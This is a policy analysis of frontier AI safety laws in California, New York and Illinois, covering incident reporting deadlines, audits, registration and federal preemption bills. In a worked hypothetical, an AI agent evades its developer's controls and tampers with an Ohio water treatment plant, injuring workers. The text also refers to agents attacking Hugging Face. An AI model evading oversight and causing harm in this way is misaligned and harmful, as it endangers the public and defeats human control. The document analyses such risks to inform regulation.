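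| What about recursive self-improvement? | California must respond | Disclosure of computing, and a power to cap | Extends "verify", and adds a limit |
| What happens in an emergency? | No specific power proposed | The state can order a shutdown | Adds direct control |

"Trust but Verify" predicts that the evidence SB 53 produces will lead to stronger rules, so its position is compatible in principle with the state report's. The report can be seen as the next step in that sequence, taken after less than a year. But very little of the pressure for that step came from SB 53's own disclosures, which is awkward for the study's argument.

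Even with a state minimum, the state would still have to trust companies to some extent. Companies would know more than officials about new models for some time, and would have to write their own frameworks for everything the standards did not cover. If the minimum dealt mainly with containment, security and honest measurement, the companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities would remain important.

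### Reactions and the path to legislation

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He said "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety" and pledged to move quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". The list covers most of the report but leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement, the recommendation with the least precedent. He did promise to "calibrate further" where the evidence required it.

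The governor's office collected that statement along with praise from advocacy groups, so the collection doesn't show how strong the opposition is. Some of the supporters also have a stake in the outcome. Andrew Freedman, who called the report a "detailed roadmap", posts on behalf of Fathom, which sponsored the law on verification organisations, and AVERI exists to promote auditing. AVERI nevertheless urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers because, it said, frontier AI "is not waiting on the legislative calendar".

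Anthropic's first reaction to the report was warm but limited. Its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged that the report had moved the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive had already gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause.

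A fixed wait is simpler to enforce than a limit on "recursive self-improvement", because an inspector can check two dates. In the invented example above, where the fourth model took about two and a half months to build, the wait would roughly double the time between generations. Officials would still have to decide when a model counts as "much stronger", and the company would have to use the time for testing. Support from a leading developer helps, but large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than small competitors can, which is another reason to define the covered companies carefully.

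Governor Newsom wanted to start on new legislation before leaving office. In late November, Saxena (2026) reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that he was pressing for quick action on bills that would require outside oversight of large developers and give the state shutdown powers. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

Even a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028, and an agency would need more time to write standards. Hashim and colleagues think it premature to give up on policy, though they report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. Legislators could use the faster route, which requires a two-thirds vote, to pass a short bill requiring companies to report quarterly figures on automated research. Companies already have much of that information, and the state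 could start collecting it before writing any safety standards.

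## How the choices carry over to other states and a federal law

New York and Illinois have enacted laws that reuse most of SB 53's text, and members of Congress have proposed national versions. Singer and colleagues write that many of their questions will stay relevant even if a government adopts only part of "trust but verify". They expect that many governments will want to be confident that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before allowing its release.

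SB 53 is a poor template for a government that wants to see test results before a model is released. A developer may publish its transparency report at the moment of release, and neither New York nor Illinois changed that. A government that wants the results earlier would have to write its own rule.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's law only partly fits Singer and colleagues' claim that SB 53 "inspired" the other two laws, because the state's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes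 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits.

Illinois restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

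The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares the California Legislature's text with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

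| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
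| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
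| First yearly incident summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York and California require nearly identical frameworks, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. One difference in wording could matter, because California requires a company to describe how it approaches a subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles that subject. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" safeguards might satisfy California's requirement but would be harder to defend under New York's.

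A bigger difference is that New York's new office may adopt regulations to carry out the law. It may also consider requiring more reporting or publication if that would help safety and transparency. The law mentions information gathered after an incident and delivery of frameworks to the office. New York could probably introduce a common template or standard follow-up questions after an incident without going back to the legislature, while California could only invite companies to cooperate.

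Registration addresses another weakness of SB 53, that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company considers itself covered. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its offices, contacts and major owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Neither law lets officials reject a company, so registration is not a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The penalty clauses also refer to a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. The list may do more good than the fine, because rivals and journalists can ask why a company is missing from it.

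The registered companies also share the cost of running each scheme. California's act has no such fee, and it assigned the work to an agency that also handles other emergencies.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's transparency section, which includes the company's duty to follow its own framework. The report must explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

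Illinois also gives the auditor a right of access, which California's two audit laws of 2026 do not. The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

But the company still picks its auditor, and the audit mainly tests compliance. Because a vague promise is hard to audit, mandatory audits make the wording of frameworks more important and give companies another reason to keep it vague.

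State officials may not see much more than the public does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If either office asks, the company must also give it access to the report "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted copies that the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have some. But no provision clearly entitles officials to demand one.

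Illinois's audits could still help California by giving SB 53, in effect, the mandatory audit that California's legislators voted to remove. A developer will probably publish one framework for all three states. If an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois finds that the company did not follow it, California's Attorney General can read the finding on the company's website and question the company.

Illinois also has stronger whistleblower protection, at least on paper. New York's text has no whistleblower section. Illinois copied California's narrow protection for safety staff, but its general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a practice that poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. California's general law does not cover reports of dangerous but legal practices. But most of the engineers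 who most need this protection work in California, where they probably could not rely on Illinois employment law.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company sells a frontier model nationwide and also uses it internally. In March 2027, an agent running on that model evades the company's controls and tampers with a water treatment plant in Ohio, causing a chlorine leak that injures two workers. Because a loss of control caused bodily injury, the event is a critical safety incident under all three states' laws.

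The company's engineers link the leak to the agent at 3 p.m. on Tuesday 2 March and find that it can still reach the plant's controls. The lawyers conclude at 6 p.m. on Thursday 4 March that the event meets the legal definition.

The most urgent duty is the same under all three laws. Because lives are in imminent danger, the company has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police in Ohio. One call would satisfy all three laws. The requirements for formal reports are less uniform.

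| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Cal OES | The Department of Financial Services office | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Deadline | 17 March, or 19 March if "discovery" means the lawyers' conclusion | 3 p.m. on 5 March, or arguably 6 p.m. on 7 March | 3 p.m. on 5 March |
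| Form | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether it involved internal use | The same | The same |

New York gives two starting points joined by "or" and does not specify which one governs. A cautious company would use the earlier one and could send the same page of text to all four offices by Friday afternoon. A less cautious company could wait until 17 March to notify California, where it has its headquarters, twelve days after Illinois and last of the three states.

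It is unclear whether Illinois could fill the gap. Its officials may pass reports to the federal government and to the state's own legislature, governor and agencies, but the Illinois act does not mention other states. New York's office may, at its discretion, send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include California, Ohio or a foreign government. If the breach of Australia's Medicare portal had been reportable, New York would have had the clearest authority to warn Australia directly.

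If nobody had been hurt in the example, the company would not have had to report the loss of control in any of the three states. New York and Illinois copied California's injury requirement before the July attack on Hugging Face exposed the problem with it. Illinois finished its bill in late June.

If the injuries happened but the company had never released the model and ran it only on computers in California, the company would owe New York no report, because New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Illinois has no such limit on its reporting section, though a court might hesitate to apply an Illinois law to a model with no connection to the state. New York's restriction is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. During the most dangerous period, when only the developer is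 using a model, SB 53 may be the only one of the three laws that clearly applies to a Californian company.

### Duplication and conflict

Most of the duplication is harmless paperwork. A large developer will send its summaries about internal use to three offices instead of one and file two registrations on different schedules. The yearly incident summaries are more of a nuisance because all three must be anonymised, so a researcher who added up the totals could count one incident as three. The Ohio leak, for example, would appear in California's and New York's summaries in January 2028 and in Illinois's a year later. The states could prevent such miscounts by giving each incident a shared case number.

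A large developer that hid the leak could also owe penalties of up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million altogether. For a repeat offence, the total could reach $7 million, because New York and Illinois triple their maximum.

None of the three laws forbids anything that another requires. A company that reports within 72 hours, writes its framework in detail and commissions the Illinois audit should satisfy all of them. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three "a de facto national compliance standard". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an emerging patchwork. Both papers come from law firms that advise the same kind of client. The first description seems more accurate for now, because the laws differ more in their deadlines and filings than in what a company must do about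 safety.

Conflict is more likely over interpretation. A Cal OES official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. From January 2027, officials in two other states will apply the same wording to new events and could reach the opposite conclusion. Most companies would then probably report to all three states to be safe. That would be good, because the strictest reading in any one state would produce evidence for all of them.

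The state laws may also come to differ. If California follows its November recommendations and counts heavy spending on AI research as well as revenue, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could be a large developer there but not in New York or Illinois.

### Which choices travel well

The coverage rules are the easiest to copy. A state with no AI companies can adopt the computing and revenue thresholds as they stand, because the revenue test counts a company's worldwide sales and models reach customers everywhere. A new state cannot easily copy the ability to check which companies meet the thresholds. Registration helps with this and costs little.

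Other states can also copy California's rules on what frameworks must contain, but a fourth state would gain little by repeating them, because officials in Ohio, for example, can already read the frameworks on the companies' websites. A new law is worth having only if it requires more detail, or if the state has an attorney general willing to enforce it and staff who can tell a broken promise from an ambiguous one. New York's wording and its power to write rules suggest that its legislators thought about this more than California's did.

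The people needed for verification are in short supply. Illinois has created demand for auditors before the profession exists. California is building that profession but doesn't require anyone to use it, so the two policies would work better together. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, when California must also have its application rules and criteria for verification organisations ready. The Illinois act does not prevent a developer from hiring an organisation that California has approved.

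An auditor does not need to be near the state that requires the audit, because the work takes place at the company's offices. But if every state required a separate audit, they would quickly run out of auditors. Ten states that each required their own yearly audit of five developers would need 50 audits a year. If all ten accepted the same audit of each developer, auditors would have to complete only five and could spend far longer on each. A state that wants audits would do better to accept a good one from elsewhere than to design its own.

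Triage is the hardest part of the system to carry over to other states. Any legislature can easily copy a 72-hour deadline, but the report is useless if nobody at the agency that receives it can judge how dangerous the event is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions of an incident reporting system and rightly begins with its policy goal. Wei later helped write the Carnegie study. A state that mainly wants to protect its residents needs quick warnings and good contacts with local hospitals and utilities. One that wants to learn how models fail could get most of what it needs by reading reports that California or New York has already analysed.

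Wei and Heim also define an incident as an event that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. The three state laws mostly leave these out. A state writing a new law should prefer this definition to California's if it has the staff to handle more reports. Otherwise, it would do better to arrange to receive another state's reports. Having three teams read the same reports would be a poor use of people whom companies and auditors also want to hire.

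Location still matters for some kinds of verification. California can interview employees, protect whistleblowers and subpoena companies based there. Other states can do some of this from a distance, but more slowly, and companies could more easily challenge their jurisdiction.

### What a federal law could add

Congress could solve some of these problems, starting with who tests the models. The three states rely on evidence from developers or from auditors that developers hire. A federal law could give the government's own testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a right to test models before release. Developers could not then choose a lenient examiner. If CAISI ran the same test on every company's model, legislators could also compare the results, which they cannot do with the companies' own reports. CAISI would be a sensible place to develop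 common evaluation methods, which the Institute for Security and Technology warned do not yet exist.

A federal evaluator would still face pressure, because it would answer to an administration whose priorities might change after an election. If it missed a danger, there would be no second government examiner to catch it. Independent auditors would remain useful for checking companies' conduct, and perhaps occasionally for disagreeing with CAISI.

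Classified information is the strongest reason for involving the federal government. Suppose intelligence agencies know that a hostile group can produce a pathogen but has repeatedly failed to keep it stable in storage. A developer that doesn't know this might consider storage advice fairly harmless. An evaluator with a security clearance could test whether the model can help with storage and tell the company only that it needs stronger safeguards. State officials and most private auditors could not do this. However, the public would have to trust the government's account, as it now has to trust the company's.

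Under a little-noticed clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a military contract prohibited a company from revealing an incident to anyone outside the Pentagon, the company would not have to report it to Cal OES. New York and Illinois have no equivalent clause, although federal secrecy law would often lead to the same result.

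A federal law would also apply to unreleased models in any state, which would close the gap in New York's law. One office could receive each report and notify the affected states, and foreign governments would know whom to contact. Congress could place duties on American businesses that host foreign models, which SB 53 does not cover, and set penalties large enough to matter to companies of this size.

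### The White House and the states

The current administration has mostly used its influence against state AI laws. In December 2025 it issued an executive order that aimed to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. New York's law was the first major state AI law to pass despite that order, according to IAPP.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal regulation can override one if Congress has given the agency that power. To override a state AI law, an agency would need to find that power in a statute that was almost certainly written before frontier models existed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal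 attempt at preemption since December 2025. EPIC is right about the president, but its claim about agencies is a little too broad.

The order threatens states with lawsuits and funding cuts. To win a lawsuit, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, for instance by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. The three laws are similar enough that a company can comply with all of them at once, which should help the states in court. A funding cut doesn't require showing such a conflict. It leaves the law in place but makes it more expensive to pass or enforce, and poorer states with many unconnected households have the most to lose. The threat could therefore deter a fourth or fifth state from passing a similar law even if it has no effect on California.

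California and Illinois themselves override local governments on frontier AI. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State".

### The bills in Congress

Congress can at any time set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or preempt state law so that only the federal rule applies. A clause in SB 53 makes the law inapplicable where federal law preempts it, but the clause changes little because the Constitution would have the same effect without it.

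Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption would cover laws related to AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

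The draft would preempt the states' laws for three years and, in return, require audits twice as often as Illinois does. That is better than preemption with nothing in return, but it satisfied few people. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the rate the Institute for Progress cites, it would grow about 35-fold during the three-year freeze. States could not act on anything they learned in that time, even if the federal rules fitted the newer models poorly.

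How broadly "development" is read also matters. SB 53 and the two laws like it clearly regulate AI development, but it is less clear whether the phrase would also cover California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. That suit relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, but it challenges how OpenAI trains and tests its models. If the phrase did cover it, states could no longer bring suits like this one, which they have already used against a frontier developer, or enforce the AI laws they have barely tried.

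Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It took its provisions on audits and transparency reports from the larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It has tiers based on developer size, much as SB 53 does. Its requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A revised version in November would add recursive self-improvement, which none of the three state laws mentions, to the risks it covers.

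According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor could not achieve that, because any state could add stricter rules. The sponsors' aim therefore suggests that the bill would preempt state law, at least on the subjects it covers.

If Congress passed a federal law without preempting the states, companies could still comply with each state law by following a federal rule instead, under conditions that differ by state.

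| | What the federal rule must contain | What it can replace | Condition on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting at least roughly as strict as the state's | The incident-reporting section only | Declare its intention to Cal OES |
| New York | The same | The duty to report incidents only | Declare its intention, and send the state a copy of each federal report |
| Illinois | Equivalent incident reporting and equivalent independent audits | Potentially the whole act | Declare its intention to the emergency agency |

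California and New York may accept a suitable federal rule but do not have to, while Illinois's agency must designate one that qualifies. A federal law with a 15-day deadline and no audits might satisfy California. It would probably not qualify in New York because of the deadline, and certainly not in Illinois because it lacks audits. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of qualifying in all three states because it includes both audits and incident reports.

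New York's requirement that the state receive copies of federal reports is the best idea in the table, because the company writes only one report and the state still learns what happened. California's act lets Cal OES forgo its own reports without any guarantee that the federal government will share the ones it receives.

### SB 53 as a national standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in November 2025 against using SB 53 as a federal standard, objecting that officials would depend on tips and media reports. The Hugging Face attack strengthened that objection because officials learned about it from OpenAI's voluntary announcement.

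The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, takes a more favourable view. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Bailey also credits transparency laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

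These positions are partly compatible, because a law can be a reasonable starting point and still be inadequate as the only national rule. The disagreement depends largely on whether states could keep stricter rules. If Congress enacted SB 53 as a floor that states could exceed, almost nobody would be worse off. Illinois would keep its audits, New York would keep its power to make rules, and a national minimum would remain if a court struck down California's law.

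If Congress enacted SB 53's text and preempted the states, the country would gain little. The large developers already publish their frameworks and transparency reports for California, and anyone in the United States can read them. The federal law would mostly require companies to publish the same documents again, while preemption would remove the only mandatory audit and the only agency with broad power to request more information. Preemption would be easier to justify for a law that did what states cannot, such as giving CAISI access to unreleased models and using classified information to test them.

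There are three sets of state rules, they share their definitions, and their heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Companies have a fair complaint about the prospect of fifty different sets, which would burden a small developer more than OpenAI. The case for uniformity would be stronger if the states' rules had begun to conflict.

Singer and colleagues hope that California's experiment will provide "real-world evidence" for federal policy. Comparing California with the other two states could provide better evidence than California alone, because their laws differ. Congress could learn whether a 72-hour deadline produces earlier warnings or just less detailed reports, and whether mandatory audits find broken promises. But Illinois's audits do not begin until January 2028, so a three-year freeze enacted in early 2027 would stop them before they started.
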